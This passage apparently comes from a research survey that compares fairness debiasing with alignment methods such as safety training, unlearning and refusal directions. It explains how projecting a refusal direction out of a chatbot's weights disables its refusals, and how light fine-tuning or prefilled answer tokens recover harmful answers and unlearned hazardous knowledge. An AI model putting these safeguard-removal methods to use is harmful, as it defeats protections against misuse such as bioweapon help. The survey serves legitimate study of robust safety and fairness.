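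The eight failures include retraining, which is usually the standard for perfect unlearning. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model again without any pictures of birds. Restoration raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%. They explain that the pretrained model already had robust features for birds, and fine-tuning without birds didn't remove them.

This explanation is plausible, but the result also raises a problem with the test. The test inserts features from the original model, at ten times the difference. A correct label therefore shows that the treated model's later layers can still use bird features, but not that the treated model would have produced them by itself. The conclusion about EU-K has the opposite weakness, because a reset layer may be unable to use features that earlier layers still compute. The test is better at locating where a method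 has broken the path from picture to label than at establishing whether the information is gone.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

The retrained classifier would count as a success under the definition of unlearning that privacy researchers use, at least for the fine-tuning data. It never trained on the forgotten pictures. Bogen and colleagues argue that a good deal of confusion comes from pursuing two goals under one name. What they call removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on a model's weights. Output suppression means preventing the model from generating certain content. (Removal in this sense is about where knowledge came from, and not about how hard it is to recover.)

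Removing the influence of training data doesn't guarantee that a model will stop producing similar outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and retrain, and the model might still draw something that looks like Spiderman, because generative models combine what they have learned in new ways. Conversely, an output filter could block the drawing while the copyrighted pictures continued to influence the weights.

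Neither data removal nor output suppression quite covers the dangerous abilities that concern safety researchers. Removal can't target knowledge that a model has pieced together from many sources, and suppression requires developers to anticipate every form the answer might take. Łucki and colleagues' results suggest that RMU works mainly as suppression, although it looks like removal because it changes the weights.

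### Starting from weights that never held the knowledge

If the knowledge survives in weights that unlearning leaves unchanged, a developer can avoid the problem by using new weights. Distillation after unlearning trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the treated model. The student starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs. If they contain no information about pathogens, the student has no examples from which to learn about them. Suppression in the first model can therefore lead to something much closer to removal in the second.

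The method depends on the treated model's outputs not revealing the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. If the model still gives the right answer slightly more probability than the others, it might pass some of that knowledge to the student, especially if the student learns from the model's full probabilities and not just the text it generates. Training a capable student also takes far more computation than adjusting a few layers with RMU.

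The other approach is to keep the dangerous material out of pretraining, which Łucki and colleagues considered nearly impossible to do completely. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data and reported that they resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts was enough to undo most of RMU's effect on a model of about the same size. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so the results can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest a difference in kind. A filtered model has little knowledge of the subject to recover, so an attacker has to teach it.

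Removing knowledge by filtering the training data doesn't make a model safe in every respect. A filtered model can presumably still use a dangerous document that someone puts in the prompt. A larger model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, as Bogen and colleagues' argument about generalization implies. And filtering doesn't help with models that developers have already trained, which are the ones unlearning was meant to address.

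### Unlearning stereotypes

Fairness researchers have meanwhile begun to use unlearning against social bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, introduced a method called BiasUnlearn, which trains a small set of added weights to minimize

L = 0.4 L_forget + 0.4 L_retain + 0.2 L_KL

L_forget is the NPO loss on stereotypical sentences. L_retain is ordinary training on the same sentences with the stereotype reversed, and L_KL penalizes changes to the model's predictions on unrelated text. L_forget and L_retain both push the model away from the stereotype, so it could end up with the opposite bias. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues mix some reversed sentences into the forget set, and swap the forget and retain sets for any type of bias where the correction overshoots.

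Liu and colleagues measured bias mainly with StereoSet, which presents pairs of sentences and counts how often a model assigns the stereotypical one a higher probability. The ideal score is 50%. BiasUnlearn lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 67.69% to 51.71% and that of Mistral 7B from 65.19% to 49.92%, with little effect on their general language modeling ability. It also brought scores close to 50% on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs. However, they ran that test on models from a different stage of training, so it is weaker evidence that a single treated model does well on both benchmarks.

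A model can score 50% by strongly favoring the stereotype in half of the pairs and the reverse in the other half, as well as by having no preference in any pair. Since BiasUnlearn swaps its training sets according to this score, the average could look balanced while many individual associations remain.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the bias could be recovered. They ran several more benchmarks, including question answering and conversation, but these all measure outputs. They didn't train a probe on the activations, check whether stereotyped words still cluster together, or retrain the treated model to see whether the stereotypes came back. It would be fairly easy to adapt Deeb and Roger's design by retraining the model on stereotypes about professions, for example, and checking whether it also regains those about religion.

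In one experiment, they trained the added weights on a base model and inserted them into the instruction-tuned version, which lowered Llama's score from 66.04% to 50.75%. They infer that the bias forms in pretraining and persists through fine-tuning. The same added weights work on both models, which fits this account, but they could work either by cancelling the shared bias or by adding something that covers it up.

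They also predict that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased too. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they added the patch to a model that had already been fine-tuned. Earlier results give reasons to doubt the prediction. Refitting a classifier undid about two thirds of LEACE's reduction in bias, and Łucki and colleagues restored most of a model's hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning it on harmless text.

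## When leftover information matters

A bias or an ability can return only if some trace of it remains in the model, but a model can also hold information that it never uses. This possibility most weakens the findings on word embeddings and concept erasure, where the main evidence is that a classifier can predict gender from the vectors. It weakens the dialect findings less, because they concern choices the models made themselves. The experiments on safety training, refusal and unlearning recovered whole answers, which a probe cannot do, but usually by attacking the model. An ability that nobody ever elicits may also be harmless.

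### What a probe's score is worth

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to check whether a probe had memorized its answers. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag the same in every sentence. These tags follow no pattern, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined the probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on this control task.

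A small neural network trained on vectors from ELMo, an early language model, predicted the real parts of speech 97.3% of the time and the random tags 92.8% of the time, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe did almost as well on the real task, at 97.2%, but got only 71.2% of the random tags right. The network's score is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, since the network could have learned almost any labelling of the words. Limiting it to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

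*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. Its own probe predicted 74.48% of random tags correctly, which would have ranked it as the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. A representation that identifies each word already contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag.

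Gonen and Goldberg tested their classifier on words it had not seen in training, so memorization can't explain their result. With random labels, it would have been right about half the time on those words. It did far better, so the vectors contained gender information, though the test doesn't show whether anything would use it.

### Deleting a property and watching what changes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced amnesic probing, which directly tests whether a model uses a property. They used INLP to delete a property from BERT's final vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

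| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

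A probe could easily find where phrases start and end, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after researchers removed this information. Removing part-of-speech information made its predictions much worse. When the researchers supplied the correct parts of speech again and retrained the prediction layer, accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that losing this information had caused the decline.

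In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's pretraining, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. So information that makes no difference to one task can make a small difference to another. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, before the researchers deleted them.

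INLP is imprecise for this purpose, since it deleted 264 directions to remove information about 12 parts of speech. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE, on three properties. For two of the properties, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP did, so the INLP results give no evidence that the model used those properties. Deleting random directions did not do more damage than mean projection or LEACE.

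### How a probe can mislead about removal

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a probe for one concept will also use a correlated concept, even when this doesn't make the probe more accurate. Suppose gender and profession are correlated, and each has its own number in a vector. A probe could predict gender perfectly from the gender number alone. But a probe trained to find the widest gap between the groups will also use the profession number if that widens the gap for the examples nearest the boundary.

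Projecting out such a probe's direction can make a fair classifier unfair. In an invented example, two surgeons have the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number encodes profession and the second gender. A classifier labels anyone with a positive first number a surgeon, so it labels both correctly. If the gender probe has learned the slanted direction (1, 2), projecting it out turns the vectors into (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1). The classifier now labels only the second person a surgeon, although the original vectors differed only in gender.

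To test this on text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so the classifiers could not learn to rely on it. Erasing the concept should then have changed nothing. But whenever the concept and the task were correlated, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance on a dataset of sentence pairs and to below 60% on two datasets of tweets. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers were using the concept. Stopping INLP early, when accuracy began to fall, left a classifier that depended on the concept more than before in a synthetic dataset where the concept and task labels agreed 80% of the time.

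Correlation between the task and the concept also makes a probe's score after debiasing hard to interpret. If task and concept agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from task information alone. A score of 80% is therefore consistent with debiasing having removed all other information about the concept, but doesn't prove that it did.

Kumar and colleagues recommend examining the classifier's predictions instead, particularly for people who don't fit the correlation, such as female surgeons. Their spuriousness score is

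ψ = |1 − A/A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on those examples and A* is the accuracy of a classifier known not to use the concept. If these are 72% and 90%, the score is 0.2. It measures use, but only on the examples tested.

### Whether bias in the vectors predicts bias in applications

Fairness researchers have compared intrinsic bias, measured in the model itself, with extrinsic bias, measured in an application. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models using two kinds of word embeddings. They made some embeddings less biased and others more biased by changing the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. They then used each embedding to work out whom pronouns refer to in English, or to detect hate speech in English and Spanish, and compared errors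 across groups.

Scores on the Word Embedding Association Test had no consistent relationship with these errors. For pronouns, the scores had a moderate positive correlation with errors for one kind of embedding and no significant correlation for the other. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, no setting gave a positive correlation.

This is evidence against the association test, but it doesn't show that leftover bias is harmless. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say in a footnote that they left out projection methods because, as Gonen and Goldberg had shown, these don't change which words cluster together. They expected such methods to improve the test score without changing bias in applications. The results also depend on the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words from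 the applications' own tests and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, had more success with a probe. They trained it on growing portions of the data and measured how well it predicted the gender labels in the next portion. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits it takes to transmit them, so a higher compression score means the gender information is more accessible. For pronouns, this score accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, compared with 25% for a version of the association test adapted to language models.

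They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on several versions of the training data to predict professions from biographies. They then retrained only the last layer on the original data. The bias columns give the correlation between a profession's gap in true positive rates and its share of women, where 0 means no relationship.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
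| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Equal numbers of women and men, by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Equal numbers, by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples seemed to work best, but most of the improvement disappeared after retraining. The compression score was only slightly lower than for the original data, which was an early sign that the improvement might not last. The model trained without gendered words had the lowest compression score and stayed stable after retraining, although it had never improved much on this bias measure. It did better on some of the others.

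The probe's success may not carry over to new data. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the correlation test but measured compression on a different dataset from the one used for the application. Compression then accounted for only 2.5% of the variation.

### Removing bias before fine-tuning

If leftover bias causes later discrimination, removing it before fine-tuning should help. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa on more than 400,000 biographies and on nearly 130,000 Wikipedia comments that the model had to classify as toxic or not. They projected bias out of the model's representations to varying degrees, added noise to its embeddings, or replaced its pretrained weights with random ones.

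The projection reduced the model's bias before fine-tuning but hardly affected it afterwards. At every strength of projection, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". On its own, this result could mean that the projection left recoverable bias behind, as it does in word embeddings. The model with random weights is more informative, because it started with no learned bias. After training on the biographies, it had much the same pattern of gaps as the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93 across professions. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64. Without pretraining, the typical bias was slightly lower, but the largest biases were not.

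So the fine-tuning data could produce the gaps on its own. In Steed and colleagues' statistical analysis, a 10% increase in a profession's share of women was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates, while a large change in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Yet balancing the data did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they point out that it doesn't change how the biographies describe women and men. Balancing did reduce bias on Orgad and colleagues' measure, but only until they retrained the last layer.

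Other interventions have had better results. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a model to be less biased on one task can reduce its bias after ordinary fine-tuning on another. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained three newer language models to give "women" and "men" equal probability when asked, for example, who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then used the models to make predictions about credit, employment and income, and found fairer results in most settings. The effect of earlier debiasing evidently depends on the method, the model and the task.

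Fine-tuning also gives a model new data that can override what it learned before, while prompting does not. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared four chat models' gender bias in next-word probabilities with their bias when answering multiple-choice questions about pronouns. Across occupations, the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.94, so the same occupations stayed the most stereotyped. But the bias could still shrink, as it did for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, where the average fell from 22.0% to 9.9%. Both measures are based on outputs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to information that only a probe can find.

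### The case for judging behaviour alone

Systems harm people through what they do, and a vector that reveals gender to a probe does no harm by itself. Judging behaviour also avoids an impossible standard, because no practical method can guarantee that every classifier will fail to find a concept. Trying to meet that standard can destroy useful information or, as Kumar and colleagues showed, make a fair classifier unfair. They argue that requiring fair predictions is a better-defined task, and a more relevant one when the aim is fair decisions.

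Some of the information is also worth keeping, since a chatbot has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it. Judging by Steed and colleagues' experiment, a developer could delete every trace of a bias and the model could still relearn it from the next dataset it is trained on.

### The case for treating leftovers as a risk

A behavioural test covers only the situations the tester thought to include. Orgad and colleagues' balanced model would have passed such a test at first, then failed it after someone retrained the model's last layer. The retraining didn't change the model's internal representations, so a developer who had examined them beforehand could have anticipated the problem. Orgad and colleagues advise developers to inspect a debiased model before using it for something else, though they don't conclude that this kind of debiasing is worthless.

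This argument holds only if someone could later use the information more easily than they could get it elsewhere. The model doesn't have to be using it today. Stereotypes about professions are easy to learn from an ordinary set of biographies, so deleting them beforehand may gain little. Expertise about dangerous pathogens is much harder to acquire, so leaving it in a model is more serious.

### Four conditions that decide between them

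The two positions lead to different advice only when a system's future use may differ from its test. This can happen when someone retrains the system, attacks it, gives it unfamiliar inputs or reuses its representations in another system. The table shows where each condition applies.

| Treatment | Later retraining | Determined adversary | Unfamiliar inputs | Reuse in other systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
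| Debiased word embeddings | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Concept erasure | Yes | If the concept is private | Yes | Yes |
| Preference training against prejudice | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Probably |
| Safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes | If others get the weights |
| Refusal directions | Yes | Yes | Yes | If others get the weights |
| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Partly | If others get the weights |

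**Leftover information matters when more training follows the fix.** This always happens with word embeddings, because they do nothing until someone trains a program to use them. Refitting a classifier undid much of LEACE's improvement in fairness, and light fine-tuning brought back both harmful answers and supposedly unlearned knowledge. However, the dialect prejudice appeared without any retraining.

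Retraining matters most when leftover information makes it easier. Steed and colleagues' model learned the gender gaps even though it started with random weights, so it didn't need leftover information. But leftover information was essential when a model regained hazardous biology knowledge after fine-tuning on ten harmless texts.

A determined attacker needs only one input or edit that works, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance. Leftover abilities are therefore a serious problem for safety training, refusal and unlearning, though how serious depends partly on who has access to the weights. A company that keeps its weights private can reasonably accept some leftover abilities that would be dangerous in a published model.

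Leftover information is riskier when erasure is supposed to conceal something about a particular person, such as the race of a tweet's author, because a nonlinear classifier may still recover it. The risk is smaller for stereotypes in word embeddings. Few people would attack an embedding to learn that nurses are stereotyped as female, and an employer who wants to discriminate has easier ways to do it.

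**Unfamiliar inputs.** The dialect findings are the clearest case. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) shows that even training aimed at dialect bias may not carry over to a new format. Fine-tuning reduced bias overall when models judged one speaker at a time. When models compared two speakers directly, fine-tuning reduced the differences for some traits, such as rudeness, but increased them for others, including intelligence and laziness.

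The other treatments have similar gaps. For example, hard debiasing has a gap with first names, LEACE with patients who share a diagnosis, safety training with answers that have already begun, and refusals with persuasive wording. The evidence is weaker for unlearning, because a model that can still pick the right answer from a list may not be able to give useful help.

Leftover information matters when vectors are reused in other systems. People publish word embeddings, including erased vectors, so that others can build on them, and the publisher can't test every later use. Testing is also harder because low measured bias on one dataset may not predict low bias on another, as *Choose Your Lenses* found.

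A chatbot's representations can end up in other systems too. Arzaghi and colleagues tested language models as feature extractors, which turn a person's data into numbers for a separate classifier. Training a chatbot to give unprejudiced answers doesn't ensure that such a classifier will be unbiased, because it uses the model's representations instead of its answers. For safety training, refusal and unlearning, reuse mostly means adapting a model's weights, which still contain whatever the treatment failed to remove. Distillation is an exception, because the new model learns only from the old one's outputs.

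## What alignment researchers took from the fairness literature and what they overlooked

In 2022 Fabien Roger, who later designed the split relearning test with Deeb, used two erasure methods from fairness research to look for representations of gender in GPT language models. He wanted to know how these models encode concepts, and he chose gender because it is easy to write pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. He published the results on an online forum for alignment researchers, where one of the methods' inventors replied.

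### One direction removed from GPT-2

Roger ran sentences about men and sentences about women through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and recorded the activations about halfway through its 48 layers. He trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart and projected out the direction it learned. This is one pass of INLP, which normally removes many directions in turn. A new classifier still got about 90% of the sentences right, down from 95%, and GPT-2's text was almost the same as before.

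RLACE, which searches for the direction whose removal hurts classifiers most, had a much larger effect. Classifier accuracy fell to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. Roger found the same contrast between the methods when he replaced gender with left-wing and right-wing politics. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo, RLACE's direction affected the model's abilities on every subject he tested. A large change in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that an edit has isolated gender.

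Ravfogel, first author on the INLP and RLACE papers, replied that the gap had surprised his group too. They had started work on RLACE by trying to prove that INLP was optimal. It is optimal for reducing a correlation, because the best direction to delete is then the one most correlated with the concept, but it turned out not to be optimal for classification. Roger later credited Haghighatkhah and colleagues with the explanation that satisfied him: the direction that separates two groups most cleanly need not be the one along which their averages differ most.

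Ravfogel also brought up Kumar and colleagues' criticism that INLP and RLACE rely on correlation rather than causation. Another reader thanked him for joining in and guessed from the age of his account that he came from outside the forum's usual circle, a small sign of how little contact the two groups had.

### Swapping gender between two sentences

A classifier can find gender in a direction that the model ignores, so in a follow-up on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Roger tested whether the model used a given direction. He took pairs of sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and replaced the component of one sentence's activation along that direction with the same component from the other.

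Suppose the activation is (−2, 5) for the "her" sentence and (2, 4) for the "his" sentence, where the first number is the coordinate along the proposed gender direction. Combining the first number from "her" with the second from "his" gives (−2, 4). If the model now continues as it would after "her", the first number carries the gender information that the model uses. If it continues as it would after "his", that information is elsewhere.

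The directions that ordinary probes learned mostly failed this test. They did almost as badly as the difference between the entries for "she" and "he" in the table GPT-J uses to turn activations into words, which is the nearest equivalent to the direction Bolukbasi and colleagues used. RLACE did fairly well, even on sentences much harder than the ones it had learned from, and worked to some extent in French.

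Roger then searched for the direction that did best on the swap itself:

minimize over d: Σ [D(N_A ‖ N_swap) + D(N_swap ‖ N_A)]

Here N_A is the model's prediction for the first sentence, N_swap is its prediction after the swap along d, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result slightly outperformed RLACE, although Roger warned that RLACE's answers varied between runs.

He later added a note saying he had become less excited about the method. It did much worse on ordinary web text in which he had automatically swapped pronouns and names, while mean projection and LEACE still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on standard benchmarks. A direction can evidently control whether a model writes "his" or "her" without controlling its stereotypes about men and women.

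### A joint paper on erasure

Researchers from both fields wrote *LEACE* in 2023. They included Nora Belrose and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds and studies open language models, and Ravfogel of Bar-Ilan University, where Gonen and Goldberg had worked on their 2019 paper. The abstract says erasing concepts can serve fairness, for example by preventing a classifier from using race, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Researchers can delete a concept and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

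Nothing in the paper shows that the forum exchange led to it. The paper cites a blog post about a model that plays the board game Othello, but neither of Roger's posts. It also cites Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 paper, the papers on INLP and RLACE, and Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 study of adversarial training, but not *Lipstick on a Pig*.

*LEACE* cites the 2018 study for the finding that newly trained classifiers can often recover information that adversarial training was supposed to remove. This finding is close to the 2019 warning, and Goldberg worked on both the 2018 and 2019 papers. The idea that an eraser needs an independent check therefore passed from fairness research to alignment research, but through the 2018 study.

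The paper ends with a call for experiments on concepts much narrower than parts of speech, with behavioural tests to check that erasure has the expected effect. A year later, research on refusals came close to such an experiment, using a simpler erasure method.

### The refusal post and its comments

Arditi and colleagues previewed their refusal paper in an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. It describes a way to make their projection permanent. With r as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they changed every weight matrix W whose output the model adds to its activations:

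W′ = W − r rᵀW

No component can then write anything along r, so nobody has to edit the activations while the model runs. One of these matrices is the table of token embeddings. For a single token with the embedding e, the change is

e′ = e − (e·r)r

This is the projection step of hard debiasing, with r in place of the gender direction. Researchers used it in 2016 to remove gender bias from word vectors. In 2024, others removed a chatbot's safeguard by applying the same step to its token vectors and other weights.

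Belrose asked in the comments whether the researchers had tried building LEACE into the weights in the same way. She expected it to work at least as well, because LEACE changes the activations less. Arditi answered that they had not tried it, and that their method was very simple and already seemed to do little damage. Belrose later tried LEACE on refusals with Marshall and Scherlis, and it was no improvement.

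The refusal post gained a related-work section after readers complained about missing credit. The section mentions LEACE and its use on gender bias, so a reader can get from the post to Bolukbasi and colleagues in two citations. It does not mention Bolukbasi or Gonen and Goldberg directly. The matching formula doesn't show influence either, since projection is basic linear algebra that anyone might use to delete a direction.

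One of the project's supervisors later wrote a comment that helps explain how a paper can get credit for an earlier idea. He had thought it was already standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, and had not expected the paper to be a big deal. It received over 400 citations, and he often meets people who wrongly believe that it introduced steering vectors. He thinks many readers had never come across the general idea. Researchers often learn an idea from its most striking demonstration, and for many people in alignment that was evidently a chatbot that stopped refusing requests, eight years after the gender direction was published.

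### Citation, reuse and rediscovery

Methods are the best-documented borrowing by alignment researchers. Roger used INLP and RLACE, Marshall and colleagues tested LEACE on refusals, and Gaintseva and colleagues proved that a common form of steering is a special case of LEACE. Suslik and colleagues mention hard debiasing as background to editing a model's embedding table. Methods also moved from alignment to fairness. Karvonen and Marks reduced discrimination in hiring decisions by editing activations at every layer, much as researchers had done with refusals.

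Direct citations of the 2019 finding are much rarer. The clearest case is Łucki and colleagues' paper on unlearning, but one citation doesn't show that the finding started the criticism of superficial safety training.

Qi and colleagues' work suggests that this criticism had a separate origin. In discussing earlier research, they connect shallow safety to the superficial alignment hypothesis and to studies showing that fine-tuning mostly affects the first part of a text. They don't mention debiasing, and the weakness they describe depends on position in an answer, not on information spread across a vector.

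A commenter on Roger's GPT-2 results made a similar rediscovery on a smaller scale. The commenter suggested that the model probably represents gender redundantly because gender has so many connotations, and proposed trying a narrower property, such as British or American spelling. Redundancy is essentially why the bias in word embeddings survived projection, though the commenter didn't mention the 2019 paper.

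A missing citation is weak evidence that an idea was developed independently. The refusal post at first left out closely related alignment work, at least some of which its authors knew. "Rediscovery" here means only that the authors give another origin for an idea, or none. They may still have known about debiasing.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, a 2020 book for general readers, covers bias in word embeddings in its opening chapter, before it gets to the problem of giving machines the right goals. Christian saw the two subjects as related before most of the experiments on chatbots took place. But we would need evidence from the researchers who studied refusals or unlearning to establish that the book influenced their work.

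### Six cases compared

In each case, a fix did well on its usual test but left behind something that another method could recover, and this similarity doesn't depend on who influenced whom.

| Case | What the fix targeted | Usual measure of success | What remained | How researchers recovered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debiased word embeddings | The gender component of neutral words | Stereotyped analogies, similarity to "he" and "she" | Groups of words with the same stereotype | Clustering, and a classifier trained on labelled words |
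| Concept erasure | Gender information that linear classifiers can read | Accuracy of new linear classifiers | Nonlinear traces, and differences within professions | Nonlinear classifiers, and refitting the profession classifier |
| Preference training against prejudice | Answers that people dislike | Questions that name a group | Stereotypes about dialects, and biased word associations | Prompts that only imply a group |
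| Safety training | Harmful answers | Share of harmful requests answered | The ability to continue a harmful answer | Supplying its first few tokens, and brief fine-tuning |
| Refusal directions | Compliance with harmful requests | Share of harmful requests refused | The ability to answer | Projecting out one direction |
| Unlearning | Hazardous knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on that subject | Much of the knowledge, in the weights | Fine-tuning on a few harmless texts, and projection |

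The rows for safety training and refusal directions describe two attacks on the same kind of training, so they are not fully independent evidence. Preference training against prejudice is the least certain match, because the training may never have targeted dialect bias.

The word "remained" can also refer to either information that a classifier can find or abilities that a chatbot can still use, and a remaining ability is the more serious failure.

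### Testing a fix by a measure it was not built for

Researchers in both fields learned not to trust the measure that a method optimizes. Elazar and Goldberg tested their model with a new classifier instead of the adversary used in training, and Łucki and colleagues attacked models that had passed the standard unlearning test.

Roger's follow-up tested the method carefully, but the method's weaknesses emerged only with different text and a different question, about benchmark bias. He wrote five sentence patterns for training and eleven for testing, at varying levels of difficulty. He noted that a direction optimized for the swap test would naturally do well on it, so he also tried removing the direction, which again worked better than the alternatives.

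Testing a fix on one measure it wasn't designed to pass is better than testing it on none, but passing is limited evidence that the fix worked. The measure is also no longer an independent test once developers adopt it as a target, as *Double-Hard Debias* did when it used the clustering test to choose which direction to delete.

### Deciding what counts as harm

A more basic criticism of fairness researchers is that they often measured bias without explaining what was wrong with it. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues made this criticism in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), after surveying 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that the papers' motivations were often vague or inconsistent, and that the proposed measures often didn't match those motivations. They asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

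The criticism applies directly to refusal research, because a refusal direction depends on a list of harmful requests. Suppose a share p₁ of the list concerns weapons, p₂ concerns fraud, and so on. Let μₖ be the average activation for category k and μ₀ the average for harmless requests. Before scaling, the refusal direction is

r = Σ pₖ(μₖ − μ₀)

The harm direction is an average of separate directions for each category of harm, weighted by how many examples of each the researchers happened to include. With 90 requests about weapons and 10 about fraud, the weapons direction counts nine times as much as the fraud direction. The choice of examples therefore determines what counts as harm throughout the experiment.

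*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* took its harmful instructions from three existing datasets and tested the projection on a fourth, whose ten categories include physical harm, economic harm, expert advice and adult content. A company may want its chatbot to refuse both a bomb recipe and an explicit story, but the two differ in whom they harm and how, and the story may harm no one. The mix of categories may not matter much for switching refusals on, since Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their category directions had nearly the same effect. It matters more for interpreting results, because a rise in "unsafe" answers could consist mostly of dangerous instructions or mostly of rude jokes.

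Alignment researchers did argue about this. One commenter on the post objected that a chatbot that does what its user asks is not misaligned, and that many refusals only enforce a company's censorship policy. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, agreed that much of the censorship was silly and said he didn't care whether GPT-4 used rude words. But he defended refusals as a way to limit misuse, such as terrorists using future models to make better bioweapons. Blodgett and colleagues wanted this kind of statement, but Nanda made it in a discussion after the experiment, which had treated all ten categories alike.

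Some alignment researchers have recognized the need to define harm. Unlearning research has done this better than experiments on refusals, which often take their definition from whichever benchmark is at hand. The WMDP test, for example, has a clear purpose and covers hazardous knowledge in named fields.

### Side effects on minority speakers

A fix can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Albert Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested methods for making language models less toxic. The treated models got worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to toxicity datasets, in which harmless text of this kind is more likely than other harmless text to be labeled toxic. A method that learns from those labels will suppress some of this harmless text along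 with the toxic text.

Any experiment that relies on an automatic toxicity score could have this problem, including attempts to reduce toxicity with DPO. The score could fall because the model insults people less, or partly because it avoids certain dialects and topics. To tell the difference, researchers would have to report results separately for different kinds of speakers.

The usual checks for side effects can show whether a model has become worse on average, but they are not designed to detect a large loss for a small group. Arditi and colleagues used general tests of knowledge and truthfulness, Łucki and colleagues used MMLU, and Qi and colleagues measured performance on tasks such as summarizing conversations, writing database queries and solving mathematics problems. Suppose 2% of the questions in a test are in a minority dialect, and a fix lowers accuracy on them from 60% to 40%.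 The overall score falls by only 0.4 points, which most researchers would report as no meaningful damage.

*Rejected Dialects* and Barnhart and colleagues examined how preference training treats African American English. But both set out to study dialect, and the main experiments on refusals, shallow safety training and unlearning do not routinely include such a check. Of the lessons considered here, this is arguably the most overlooked.

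Testing across dialects would also be among the easiest methods to adopt. A researcher who has already measured how often a treated model refuses harmless requests could rewrite those requests in other dialects and measure again. A poor imitation of a dialect may confuse a model for unrelated reasons, but Hofmann and colleagues' paired tweets show one way to do the translation.

### Presence and use

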